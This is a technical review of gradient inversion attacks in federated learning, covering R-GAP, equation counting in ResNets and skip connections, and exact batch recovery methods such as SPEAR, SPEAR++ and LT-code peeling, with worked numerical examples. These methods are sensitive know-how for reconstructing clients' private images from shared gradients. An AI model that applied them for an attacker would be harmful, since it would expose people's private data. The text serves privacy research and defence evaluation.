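When Zhu and Blaschko removed single skip connections from ResNets and attacked the altered networks, the reconstructions mostly got worse. Yet skip connections, like BatchNorm, seem to make the attack harder, because an attacker working back through a ResNet meets a sum of two unknowns at every block. Zhu and Blaschko explain the result with R-GAP (recursive gradient attack on privacy), their method for calculating an image from its gradient without a search.

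### Working backwards one layer at a time

Zhu and Blaschko explain R-GAP for a single image and a classifier with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The last layer multiplies the image's features f by its weights w and adds up the products. The margin μ = y·(w·f) is positive if the network picks the right class, and the loss is log(1 + e^−μ). The gradient is the features multiplied by an error signal s:

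∂ℓ/∂w = s·f  with  s = −y/(1 + e^μ)

The division formula of Phong and colleagues takes s from the gradient of the bias. R-GAP works without a bias, because the attacker also knows the weights. If they multiply each gradient entry by its weight and add up the results, they get

s·(w·f) = −μ/(1 + e^μ)

and μ is the only unknown. Suppose the features are (2, 1), the weights are (1, −1) and y = 1. The margin is 1, the error signal is −0.269, and the gradient is (−0.538, −0.269). Multiplying by the weights and adding gives −0.269, which fits μ = 1. The attacker then knows the error signal and divides the gradient by it to get (2, 1).

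The value −0.269 also fits a margin of about 1.6, which would give features of (3.2, 1.6). In a ReLU network without biases, an image 1.6 times as bright produces exactly the same gradient. Zhu and Blaschko call this image the twin. Almost every correctly classified image has one. If the network is confident, the twin is nearly black, with about 1.4 per cent of the original brightness at a margin of 5. They suggest that a gradient-matching search started from random noise often ends at the twin, which would partly explain why the search depends so much on its starting point.

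After the last layer, the attacker moves back one layer at a time. The features they have just recovered are the output of the layer before. If the activation function is invertible, they can undo it to get the values z that went into it. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero, is invertible. The attacker also carries the error signals back through the known weights. For the layer's unknown input x, this gives two sets of linear equations:

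W·x = z  (one equation for each output value)

K·x = ∂ℓ/∂W  (one equation for each weight)

Zhu and Blaschko call these weight constraints and gradient constraints. Once the attacker knows the error signals, which are held in the matrix K, each gradient entry gives a linear equation in x. The attacker solves both sets together by least squares and repeats the procedure until they reach the image. Gradient constraints alone are enough for a fully connected layer, but convolutions near the image have too few and rely on the weight constraints.

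R-GAP runs orders of magnitude faster than gradient matching, but its accuracy depends on the network. On a small six-layer convolutional network and CIFAR-10 images, its mean squared error was 0.010, compared with 0.050 for the original matching attack by Zhu, Liu and Han. When Zhu and Blaschko cut that network's second layer to 20 channels, R-GAP's error rose to 1.4, while gradient matching's was 0.053. The narrower layer left R-GAP with too few equations, while gradient matching could use equations that R-GAP doesn't.

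### Counting equations in each layer

Many entries in a ResNet-50's gradient are redundant, so counting them overstates how easy it should be to recover a single photograph. The gradient has about 170 entries for every value in an ImageNet photograph. The last layer has 2,048 × 1,000 weights, about 8 per cent of the total, but for one image each entry of its gradient is a feature multiplied by an error signal, so those two million entries contain only about 3,000 independent numbers.

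Which layer the equations come from also matters. If two images produce the same output and the same gradient at the first layer, everything after that layer is identical too, so the gradients of later weights cannot distinguish them, however many there are. In a ResNet-50, the first layer's 9,408 weights produce 802,816 output values, but the next pooling layer keeps only 200,704 of them. Even an attacker who knew all the remaining values and their original positions would have about 1.4 linear equations per unknown pixel value.

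Zhu and Blaschko therefore count separately for each layer. Their rank index is

|x| − |W| − |z| − |V|

where |x| is the number of input values, |W| the number of weights, |z| the number of output values and |V| the number of what they call virtual constraints. These arise when an earlier layer has more outputs than inputs. For example, if a layer turns a and b into a, b and a + b, the next layer's input must have a third value equal to the sum of the other two, which is one extra equation. With most activation functions these equations are not linear, so R-GAP can't use them easily, but gradient matching uses them implicitly.

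A positive index means that the attacker can't fully recover the layer's input. A negative index means that they can, if the equations are independent. The layer with the highest index sets the index for the whole network. Zhu and Blaschko tested this with gradient matching on five small networks and CIFAR-10 images:

| Rank index | −484 | −208 | 316 | 405 | 405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.000000004 | 0.0003 | 0.013 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

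The index ranks all five correctly, but it is only a count. It does not measure how strongly a small error in one layer's output distorts the recovered input, which can matter just as much. On LeNet, for instance, replacing the sigmoid with leaky ReLU raised the error of gradient matching from 0.00000004 to 0.052 and lowered R-GAP's from 0.0001 to almost zero, although the number of weights and values in each layer stayed the same.

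### Skipping one layer or two

If a skip connection goes around one layer, the layer computes

f = W·x + x = (W + I)·x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The attacker knows W, so they know W + I. There are as many outputs as before, and the gradient for W has the same form. The count of equations is therefore the same with or without the skip connection. (This derivation leaves out the activation function and normalisation.)

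A skip connection around two layers can make a large difference to the attack, especially in a bottleneck block, where the first layer squeezes the data into fewer values and the second expands them again. For example, suppose the first layer adds two input values and the second multiplies the sum by 0.5 and returns it twice. The input (1, 3) becomes 4 and then (2, 2). Any other pair that adds up to 4 gives the same output, so the attacker can't recover the input from the output alone. With a skip connection, the block returns (1, 3) + (2, 2) = (3, 5). The output values always add up to twice the input's sum, so the attacker can tell from their total of 8 that the input's sum was 4, subtract 2 from each value and recover (1, 3).

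The block computes x₂ = W₁·x₁ and f = W₂·x₂ + x₁. Suppose the input x₁ has 3,072 values, like a CIFAR photograph, the bottleneck x₂ has 768, and each layer has 324 weights shared across positions. Without the skip connection, the attacker can recover x₂ easily, but then has only 1,092 equations (768 weight constraints and 324 gradient constraints) for the 3,072 values of x₁, which is 1,980 too few.

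With the skip connection, the attacker solves for x₁ and x₂ together, which makes 3,840 unknowns. The block's output gives 3,072 equations, the relation x₂ = W₁·x₁ gives 768, and the gradient of W₂ gives 324, for a total of 4,164, or 324 more than the attacker needs. In Zhu and Blaschko's simpler version of this condition, a residual block gives too few equations only if its output values and the weights of its last layer together number fewer than its input values. The usual block always gives enough because its output is as large as its input.

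Gradient matching experiments on small networks tested the effect of skip connections. A skip connection around one layer made no difference, but one around a bottleneck allowed full recovery in a network that otherwise had too few equations. When the network had enough equations with or without the skip connection, including it gave slightly better images, which was attributed to an easier search.

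### Cuts in ResNet-18 and ResNet-101

Zhu and Blaschko then cut skip connections from complete networks. They used a narrow ResNet-18, with 16 channels in its first stage instead of the usual 64, and made two variants, one without the skip connection in the third block and one without the skip connection in the eighth and last block. They trained all three networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and attacked them with the method of Geiping and colleagues.

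Removing the third block's skip connection nearly tripled the mean squared error of the reconstructions and made the results vary more from image to image, while removing the eighth block's hardly changed the error. Both modified networks classified images slightly more accurately than the original.

The third block matters because, in the usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR images, it is the first block that shrinks the data. When the network starts with 16 channels, this block takes in 16,384 values and returns 8,192. Its two main convolutions have 4,608 and 9,216 weights. Without the skip connection, the attacker has 8,192 + 4,608 = 12,800 equations for the 16,384 inputs of the first convolution. With it, they have 8,192 + 9,216 = 17,408 equations for the block. The eighth block takes in only 2,048 values, and each of its convolutions has 147,456 weights, so the attacker has far more equations than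 inputs with or without the skip connection.

This is the best evidence that a skip connection can help gradient inversion. The researchers changed one connection at a time and kept the depth the same. As a control, they also made a cut that should have had no effect, and it had none.

The results for ResNet-101 are harder to interpret. Its blocks are bottlenecks with three convolutions, and the researchers again used a base width of 16 channels:

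| ResNet-101 | Accuracy (%) | Rank index | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.04 | −14,000 | 0.96 |
| Third block's skip connection removed | 90.36 | −14,000 | 1.8 |
| First block's skip connection removed | 90.16 | −14,000 | 1.3 |

Both cuts raised the reconstruction error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The rank index was the same for all three networks, so it did not predict the increase in error. It was also strongly negative, which should mean that the attacker can recover the images, but the attack failed on all three networks.

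The index probably stayed the same because the first convolution set it, and neither cut touched that layer. In the usual layout, that convolution turns 3,072 pixel values into 16,384 outputs with 432 weights, which gives an index of −13,744. Its surplus outputs also count as virtual constraints for all later layers, so the index can miss a shortage of equations in those layers. By the same arithmetic, removing the third block's skip connection leaves one convolution about 48,000 equations short if virtual constraints aren't counted. Zhu and Blaschko note that ReLU makes virtual constraints more complicated and less effective, so the index probably understates privacy in deep ReLU networks.

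The size of the errors is also a problem. An error of 1.8 is impossible if all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the researchers must have measured it on a wider scale. If they normalised the pixels in the usual way, a blank picture in the average colour would score about 1, which means the attack on the unchanged ResNet-101 was hardly better than a blank picture and the attacks on the variants were worse. We can learn something about how the search fails from the rise from 0.96 to 1.8, but cutting the connections does little to protect a client's photographs if the attack had already failed.

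The ResNet-18 result is stronger evidence, but it also comes from one small dataset, a narrow network and a single attack. Width matters because a wider network has more equations in every layer. With the standard 64 channels, the first convolution in the third block has 73,728 weights for 65,536 inputs, so it would have enough equations even without the skip connection. Cutting the connection protected the narrow network but might do much less for the standard one.

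### What changes for a batch

R-GAP reconstructs one image. For a batch, it returns a blend, as the division formula does. The attacker then uses the blend to work out the previous layer's output and the slopes of its activation functions, but neither matches those of any image in the batch.

Zhu and Blaschko showed this on handwritten digits and a three-layer fully connected network. With a batch of two, R-GAP returned something like a mixture of the digits, while gradient matching recovered both. With a batch of five, gradient matching sometimes also produced an image similar to R-GAP's mixture. They left open how to calculate the separate images in a batch. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) has since taken up that question with an exact method.

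Counting equations suggests that skip connections still help an attacker separate a batch. In the bottleneck example, eight images have 24,576 input values. Each image has its own 768 weight constraints, but all eight share the 324 gradient constraints. Without the skip connection, the attacker has 6,468 equations, which is 18,108 too few. With it, the eight outputs alone supply 24,576 equations, which is enough.

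But this assumes that the attacker already knows the block's output for each image, which the averaged gradient hides. The skip connection lets already separated images pass back through the block without losing information, but it does not separate them. Zhu and Blaschko do not report how the effect of a cut changes with batch size, so their experiments don't show whether the threefold increase in error would hold for a batch of 16 or 32.

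### Merged paths and greater depth

One reason to expect skip connections to make recovery harder is that error signals return to a layer along two paths, which complicates the algebra. An attacker who ignores one path gets the wrong answer. Suppose a layer's input value is 1, and its output receives an error signal of 0.3 through the next layer and 0.5 along a skip connection. The gradient entry is then 0.8, and an attacker who divides it by 0.3 gets 2.67 instead of 1.

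Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, worked out the correct procedure. Their attacker plants images in one client, collects the resulting gradients, and trains a model to turn gradients back into images. The structure of this model follows the backward pass of the network under attack, but the attacker doesn't need to know that network's weights. In a plain network, the model estimates the input of layer k from three things: the layer's output, its own gradient and the gradient of layer k + 1. If a skip connection runs from layer k to a later layer l, the model also needs the gradient of layer l. The error signal at the output of layer k is

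(signal returning through layer k + 1) + (signal returning from layer l along the skip connection)

and the attacker can estimate each part from the gradient of the layer it comes from. Because the recovery runs backwards, the attacker has already dealt with layer l by the time they reach layer k. The skip connection therefore adds a term to the calculation but no new unknown.

The measured benefit of following both paths is small. Chen and Liu attacked a 15-layer ResNet with four residual blocks. On CIFAR-10 their model reached a PSNR of 15.53 dB, against 15.32 dB for an earlier model whose fixed structure doesn't depend on the network's layout. On ImageNet the scores were 14.42 and 14.25 dB. But the gap was much wider when they used the output as the starting point for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, at 31.34 dB against 20.48 dB.

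With that combination, the ResNet leaked as much as a five-layer LeNet without skip connections, which scored 31.25 dB. The two networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of skip connections, but it is evidence against the idea that merged paths are a serious obstacle. The study's baselines are weak, though. Starting from noise, the attack by Geiping and colleagues scored 10.75 dB on the ResNet, well below what they had reported for a similar network.

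The other reason is depth. Guo and colleagues found that deeper ResNets resist gradient matching better, so they recommend more complicated architectures as a defence. If they are right, skip connections protect images indirectly, by making it practical to train networks with 50 or 100 layers.

That argument is about depth, and all the networks in their comparison of ResNets had skip connections, so it doesn't isolate their effect. A ResNet-101 may leak less than a ResNet-18, although GradInversion found that a ResNet-50 leaked more than a ResNet-18. For a network of a given depth, Zhu and Blaschko's experiments with cutting skip connections suggest that the connections increase leakage.

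### The evidence from model inversion

Researchers who say that skip connections make a network more vulnerable often cite *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (Koh, Ho and colleagues, 2024). Its experiments cover ten architectures and four attacks and are more extensive than those on gradient inversion, but they test model inversion. In most of them, the attacker uses an image generator to search for a face that a trained face-recognition model assigns to a particular person with high probability. The attack succeeds if a separate model classifies the generated face as that person.

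Koh and colleagues argue that the direct path back along a skip connection gives the attacker a stronger signal about how to change the face. To test this, the researchers removed all the skip connections from one stage of a network at a time, a stage being a group of blocks that work at the same resolution, and retrained it. These are the percentages of generated faces that the judging model recognised:

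| Network | All skip connections | None in stage 1 | None in stage 2 | None in stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 90.78 | 83.25 | 77.92 | 80.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.76 | 73.23 | 78.77 | 68.44 |
| ResNet-101 | 83.00 | 74.81 | 78.75 | 58.68 |
| ResNet-152 | 86.51 | 80.35 | 69.04 | 68.44 |

Every cut made the attack less successful. The researchers conclude that the last stage matters most, which holds for three of these four networks but not for ResNet-34.

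The cuts also made the networks less accurate, and a less accurate model is usually harder to invert. Removing the last stage's skip connections lowered ResNet-101's accuracy from 94.86 to 92.40 per cent. Accuracy fell from 94.67 to 86.86 per cent in DenseNet-121, whose skip connections append the input to the output instead of adding it. Koh and colleagues left out stage 3 because removing its connections reduced accuracy too severely. To account for the loss of accuracy, they also compared the networks at points in training where their accuracies were similar, and the attack was still weaker without the skip connections.

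The finding is therefore fairly solid for model inversion, but it does not carry over to gradient inversion. An attacker who inverts a model learns what the finished network associates with a person, and many different pictures can count as a success. In gradient inversion, the attacker wants the particular photographs that produced one gradient, so success depends on whether that gradient determines them and whether a search can find them.

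The networks from which Koh and colleagues removed skip connections had also learned something different during training. When a ResNet-101 had no skip connections in its last stage, the search still found faces that the model assigned to the right person with a probability close to 1, but far fewer of them resembled that person. The search reached high probabilities about as well as before, so weaker signals in the backward pass alone can't explain the weaker attack.

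Gradient inversion and model inversion are also affected by different cuts. Removing the skip connection of the last block of a ResNet-18 had no noticeable effect on gradient inversion, while the last stage was usually the most important one for model inversion. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different networks and images, and Koh and colleagues removed a whole stage's connections at once. But the difference fits the two explanations. In gradient inversion, the critical connection is the one around a layer with too few equations, which tends to be near the image. In model inversion, the signal has to pass through the last stage before it can reach any other.

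*From Research to Reality* (Valadi, Åkesson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study of clients in training mode, lists skip connections among the conditions that an attack on such clients needs. It cites Koh and colleagues and the survey by Guo and colleagues, neither of which tested skip connections in gradient inversion. Its own ResNet experiments varied the network's width and the placement of normalisation, but every ResNet kept its skip connections. Another experiment added skip connections to an object detector but made it shallower at the same time. Skip connections may well help gradient inversion, but the support for this comes from the cuts in the narrow ResNet-18 and the algebra of the bottleneck.

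## Exact recovery of whole batches from fully connected layers

When Zhu and Blaschko gave R-GAP the gradient of two images, it returned a mixture of them. An attacker can do better if the network begins with a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU. For such networks, researchers know fairly precisely when a batch can be recovered and how much computation recovery takes. An honest-but-curious server can sometimes recover more than a hundred images almost without error.

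### Neurons that respond to one image

In the earlier example, the images were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and division at one neuron returned the blend (0.25, 0.75). If this neuron has weights (1, 1) and a bias of zero, both images activate it. Suppose a second neuron in the same layer has weights (−1, 1) and the same bias. Before ReLU, its output is 1 for (0, 1) and −1 for (1, 0). ReLU sets the negative output to zero, so only (0, 1) contributes to the neuron's gradient. If the error signal for (0, 1) is −0.4, the averaged weight gradient is (0, −0.2) and the averaged bias gradient is −0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0, 1) exactly.

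*Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls a neuron exclusively activated if only one image in the batch activates it. An attacker can't see directly which neurons are exclusive, so they start from the gradient at the last hidden layer, which has one entry for each pair of neuron and class. For an exclusive neuron, each entry is the neuron's value multiplied by the image's error signal for that class. Dividing the entries for two classes cancels the neuron's value, so all neurons exclusive to the same image give the same ratio. When two neurons share a ratio, the attacker concludes that they belong to one image, determines its label, and traces back which neurons it activated in earlier layers, which leaves only linear equations to solve.

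The method is guaranteed to work if every image has at least two exclusive neurons in the last hidden layer and at least one in each earlier hidden layer. On a network with a hidden layer of 512 neurons, it averaged 48.1 dB for batches of eight CIFAR-10 images that met this condition, compared with 12.5 dB for the attack by Geiping and colleagues.

How often ordinary batches meet the condition depends on the network and the data. With 1,000 hidden neurons, more than 60 per cent of random batches of eight retina photographs met it. The share of vulnerable batches fell during training on faces but rose during training on skin images. Pan and colleagues also recovered batches of 128 faces at about 35 dB, but only after slightly altering the photographs so that each one activated neurons that no other did. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary batches of 128. If each image in a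 batch of B activated a random half of the neurons, a neuron would respond to exactly one image with probability B/2ᴮ, which is 1 in 32 for eight images and about 1 in 52,000 for twenty.

They also proved a limit on what any attacker can recover. If a batch has more images than the first layer has neurons, and no image has an exclusive neuron there, infinitely many other batches produce the same gradient. A first layer with fewer neurons than pixels doesn't respond to some patterns, so adding one of these patterns to an image changes nothing in the rest of the network. The gradient also stays the same if the amounts added to the images, weighted by each image's error signal, sum to zero at every neuron. That is one condition per neuron, so when there are more images than neurons, the conditions can always be met with amounts that aren't all zero.

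For a first layer of seven neurons and a batch of eight, Pan and colleagues made images that were almost unrecognisable but had the same gradient as the originals to within rounding error. They suggested a narrow first layer without ReLU as a defence.

### Factoring the gradient

Large batches rarely have many exclusive neurons, but Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, showed that an attacker can manage without them. Let G be the weight gradient of the first layer, with one row per neuron and one column per pixel. Let X hold the images, one per row, and let D hold the error signals, with a row for each neuron and a column for each image, already divided by the batch size. Then

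G = D · X

and each entry of the bias gradient is the sum of a row of D. Every row of G is a mixture of the same B images, so G has rank B (if the images and their error signals are linearly independent), and the attacker can read the batch size from it.

The difficulty is that many pairs of matrices have the product G. To see this, add a third neuron with weights (1, −1) to the example. Only the image (1, 0) activates it, with an error signal of 0.8, or 0.4 after averaging. The attacker sees the gradients in the second column:

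| Neuron | Weight gradient | Signals if the images are (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Signals if the images are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 and 0.3 | −0.3 and 0.7 |
| 2 | (0, −0.2) | 0 and −0.2 | 0.4 and −0.6 |
| 3 | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 and 0 | 1.2 and −0.8 |

Both pairs of images reproduce the weight gradients, and both sets of signals add up to the correct bias gradients. In general, if G = L · R, then G = (L · Q) · (Q⁻¹ · R) for every invertible B × B matrix Q.

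The image (0.6, 0.4) would give neuron 2 an output of −0.2 before ReLU. ReLU would set this to 0, so the neuron's error signal would also have to be 0, not 0.4. The grey images are therefore impossible.

SPEAR uses these zeros to find the columns of Q. It starts with an arbitrary factorisation, picks B − 1 neurons at random, and guesses that one image activates none of them. One direction q makes L · q zero at those neurons. If the guess is right, L · q gives that image's error signals at every neuron, up to scale.

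Let L be the matrix of false signals in the last column of the table. With two images, the attacker picks one neuron at a time and finds a vector q whose product with that neuron's row of L is zero. Neuron 2 has the row (0.4, −0.6), so q = (3, 2) works. Multiplying L by this q gives (0.5, 0, 2), which is five times the true signals of the image (1, 0). In the same way, neuron 3 gives q = (2, 3) and the product (1.5, −1, 0), which is five times the true signals of the image (0, 1). The attacker finds the scale from the bias gradient, (0.4, −0.2, 0.4), because the true signals of the two images must add up to it. With the scaled q vectors as the columns of Q, the images are given by Q⁻¹ · R.

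Neuron 1 is a bad guess because both images activate it, and it gives (0, 1, 6), which matches neither image. With only three neurons, counting zeros can't expose a bad guess, because any guess produces a zero at the neuron the attacker picked. In a layer of 200 neurons, a right guess produces about 100 zeros, while a wrong one usually produces little more than the B − 1 that the attacker forced. SPEAR discards guesses with too few zeros, then selects the set of B directions whose reconstructed images would switch off the right neurons. It can check this because the server knows the weights.

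The method needs a ReLU directly before or after the fully connected layer, and a bias to fix the scale. It doesn't need the labels or any image prior. The batch size B must not exceed either the number of neurons or the number of input values. No image may be a linear combination of the others, so the method can't separate exact duplicates. For each image, the ReLU must also output zero at B − 1 or more neurons. If it does so at about half of the neurons, the largest recoverable batch is about half the width of the layer.

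### The cost of guessing

As batches grow, the search becomes too slow long before the gradients lack the information needed to recover the images. A given image is off at B − 1 randomly chosen neurons with probability 1/2ᴮ⁻¹, so each extra image roughly doubles the number of guesses. Dimitrov and colleagues calculated that a batch of 16 takes about 180,000 guesses. By the same formula, a batch of 100 would take about 3 × 10³⁰.

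In practice, SPEAR recovered batches of up to about 25 images. With 20 images and a six-layer network of 200 neurons per layer, it recovered 99 of 100 batches on each dataset, including ImageNet photographs at 720 × 720 pixels, in less than three minutes per batch. The average PSNR on the ImageNet photographs was 125.6 dB, which corresponds to an error of less than a millionth of the pixel range. On a similar ImageNet task, the attack by Geiping and colleagues scored 19.6 dB even though it had the true labels. With 24 images, SPEAR's success rate fell to 63 per cent because more batches needed over two billion guesses, the researchers' limit. With 2,000 neurons per layer, SPEAR still recovered every batch of 24 images.

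Dimitrov and colleagues also combined the two attacks. Gradient matching first produces rough pictures, which are used to estimate the neurons each image probably leaves switched off. SPEAR then picks its neurons from those groups instead of from the whole layer. This recovered all ten test batches of 50 small photographs and six out of ten batches of 100. In the other four, it found more than 97 of the 100 directions. The combination depends on a good start, which gradient matching provided here, reaching at least 26.5 dB alone.

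Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR++*, replaced the random guesses with a search. A correct direction q makes many entries of L · q zero, and finding such directions is a well-studied problem called sparsely used dictionary learning. Counting zeros gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so they minimise the sum of the absolute values of the entries instead, starting from a million random directions of length 1. The running time then grows polynomially with the batch size. These are the percentages of 100 CIFAR-10 batches that they recovered almost exactly:

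| Neurons per layer | Images in the batch | Batches recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95 |
| 200 | 30 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7 |

A different optimiser raised the last figure to 77 per cent. The largest recoverable batch grows with the layer's width, but more slowly.

Local training steps weakened several attacks on convolutional networks but had less effect on recovery from fully connected layers. A client with 150 images made 15 passes over them in batches of 30, or 75 steps in all, before returning its weights. Bakarsky and colleagues still recovered 92 per cent of these 150-image sets, although they lowered the threshold for success to 25 dB. The layer had 4,000 neurons and the learning rate was 0.01.

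### Peeling off one image at a time

The September 2026 attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi returns to exclusive neurons and uses each recovered image to create more of these neurons. They took the idea from Luby transform codes, which protect a file against lost packets. Some packets carry one piece of the file and others carry the sum of several pieces. A receiver who knows one piece can subtract it from the sums that include it, which may leave another piece on its own.

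In the example, the attacker first divides neuron 2's weight gradient by its bias gradient and gets (0, 1). They run this image through their own copy of the network with every possible label and keep the label that reproduces the neuron's bias gradient of −0.2. A blend of several images would fail this test for every label, so the attacker can confirm each recovery without seeing the originals. They can now calculate the image's error signal at neuron 1, which is 0.6. After averaging, the image contributes (0, 0.3) to that neuron's weight gradient and 0.3 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these from (0.1, 0.3) and 0.4 leaves (0.1, 0) and 0.1. The remainder comes from a single image, and dividing again gives (1, 0).

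According to the abstract, a passive attacker who observes "an honestly trained network" recovers 94 to 100 per cent of ImageNet batches of up to 128. The experiments don't quite support that wording. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi ran the passive tests on a network with random starting weights, and it had only two layers, a fully connected one with 1,000 ReLU neurons and an output layer. The server was honest, but the network was untrained. The percentages are also shares of images recovered, not of complete batches:

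| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The ImageNet result is still remarkable, since about 121 of 128 photographs were recovered exactly. SPEAR++ recovered no complete batch of 150 at the same width, but that test used CIFAR-10, where peeling also does worse.

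Peeling fails abruptly because it stops as soon as no neuron has exactly one unrecovered image left. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 in successive rounds and then stalled at 61.

Recovery can start only because neurons don't fire at random. If they did, a neuron would respond to exactly one image in a batch of 100 with a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. But photographs in a batch have a lot in common, such as their overall brightness, so a neuron whose random weights happen to oppose the average image stays off for nearly all of them and fires only for an unusual one. The first images recovered are therefore the atypical ones, which here were mostly darker than the rest. GradInversion also exposed atypical photographs more, though for different reasons.

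Pan and colleagues found that training had mixed effects, so it is hard to predict how well peeling would work on a trained network. In a different test, Dimitrov and colleagues needed 70 minutes per batch to recover the inputs of the fifth layer of an untrained network, but less than a minute once the network had trained for 5,000 steps.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi say that the layers after the first can be of any kind, which is true if those layers process each image separately. But the attacker has to calculate a recovered image's contribution to the gradient and subtract it. If a later BatchNorm layer runs in training mode, that contribution depends on the images still missing, so the subtraction would be wrong.

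A server that alters the model can continue the peeling for longer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi set the biases of the first layer so that each neuron responds to a chosen number of images. A few neurons respond to one image and others to progressively more, in proportions known to work well for Luby transform codes. The server recovered 98 per cent of the images in ImageNet batches of 300 without any data of its own, and 98.7 per cent of those in CIFAR-10 batches of 350 when it had one batch of similar images for calibration.

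### Fully connected layers without zeros

SPEAR and peeling rely on ReLU switching neurons off completely, which leaky ReLU doesn't do. The November 2026 attack in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* works with either activation function, but its reconstructions are approximate.

The attack relies on the proportions in each blend adding up to 1. In the two-image example, the blends (0.25, 0.75) and (−0.5, 1.5) both lie on the line through the two images, (1, 0) and (0, 1). For B images, the blends lie in a flat space of B − 1 dimensions that also contains the images. The attacker estimates this space from the gradient, then runs the gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues either inside it or with a penalty for leaving it. For 16 CIFAR images, staying inside reduces the search from 49,152 pixel values to 240 coefficients.

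The researchers tested it on a trained three-layer network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer. They compared it with the Cocktail Party Attack, an older method that separates the blends statistically, much as software can separate voices recorded by several microphones. These are LPIPS scores for small ImageNet photographs and leaky ReLU, averaged over five batches:

| Images in the batch | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
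|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of Geiping and colleagues | 0.115 | 0.192 | 0.329 | 0.406 | 0.556 |
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.156 | 0.182 | 0.229 | 0.274 | 0.394 |
| Subspace penalty | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.331 |

With ReLU, the ranking reversed. At a batch size of 32, the subspace penalty scored 0.366 and the Cocktail Party Attack 0.182. Ten or fewer neurons were active in the second layer, which is too few to estimate a space for 32 images. So the zeros that make exact recovery possible can also leave an approximate attack with too little information.

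The attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size. When the researchers set the attack's assumed batch size to 32 for a batch of 16 CIFAR images, its LPIPS improved from 0.161 to 0.034. The searches often produced the same image twice, and the extra slots allowed more attempts at recovering the missing images.

### From features back to pixels

Many convolutional networks end in fully connected layers, where these methods recover the features that the convolutions produced. The attacker must then search for an image that would produce each set of features. Because each image has its own target, the search no longer has to separate the images in the batch.

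Pan and colleagues did this for batches of eight. On VGG-13, a plain convolutional network, their attack scored 28.1 dB on photographs of skin lesions, compared with 16.2 dB for the attack by Geiping and colleagues. On ImageNet photographs, the two attacks scored 17.6 and 11.9 dB.

Dimitrov and colleagues used SPEAR on VGG-16 with batches of 16 ImageNet photographs. The recovered features had an average cosine similarity of 0.984 to the true ones, compared with 0.939 for the Cocktail Party Attack. But the reconstructed images were only slightly better, with an LPIPS of 0.362 against 0.388. Most of the remaining error came from inverting the convolutional layers.

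The subspace researchers also attacked VGG-16, but they scored only the features, not images. Without the labels, their best variant reached a similarity of 0.964 for 16 images, slightly higher than the Cocktail Party Attack. For 128 images, it reached 0.691, while the Cocktail Party Attack reached 0.933. With known labels, another variant reached 0.957 for 256 images.

*Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-CONV, which works backward through the convolutions by solving linear equations instead of searching. R-GAP also solves linear equations layer by layer, but R-CONV relies more on the gradient of each convolution. For a single image, R-CONV works even with ReLU, because an attacker who knows a layer's output can tell where ReLU's slope was 0 and where it was 1. On CIFAR-10 images, it took about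 2.5 seconds, compared with 232 for R-GAP, and was more accurate.

For a batch, R-CONV starts at the output layer. It assumes that a single image dominates the gradient of each class, divides each class's weight gradient by its bias gradient to get that image's features, and takes each set of features back through the convolutions separately. This time the activation functions must be invertible, which rules out ReLU. Eltaras and colleagues tested it on a small convolutional network and CIFAR-100:

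| Images in the batch | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images recovered | 8 | 15 | 24 | 32 |

Repeated labels would explain most of the failures to recover an image, since two images of the same class blend in that class's gradient. If the researchers drew the images at random from the 100 classes, the expected number of images that share a label with no other image in the batch would be 7.5, 13.8, 23.4 and 29.9, which is close to the number they recovered. If so, the method would do much worse on CIFAR-10, or for a client whose photographs mostly belong to one class.

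### What stops these methods on a ResNet

A ResNet begins with a convolution, so the gradient of its first layer mixes patches as well as images. The standard ResNet applies each of its 64 first-layer filters at 112 × 112 positions, so one photograph contributes 12,544 patches. To factor the gradient as SPEAR does, the attacker would need at least as many filters as patches, which is about 200 times as many as the layer has. Exclusive neurons don't help either, because a filter would have to respond to only one patch in the whole batch.

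R-CONV can work with far fewer filters, but still needs too many for a standard ResNet. If it relies on the gradient alone, a layer needs at least as many filters as the image's height times its width divided by the number of positions in the filter. The ResNet's first layer would need 224 × 224 / 49 = 1,024 filters, but it has 64. Equations from the layer's output could make up the difference, but ReLU and max-pooling discard many of those values. Eltaras and colleagues list pooling among the network features that make recovery harder, and their reconstructions were already worse at 112 × 112 pixels.

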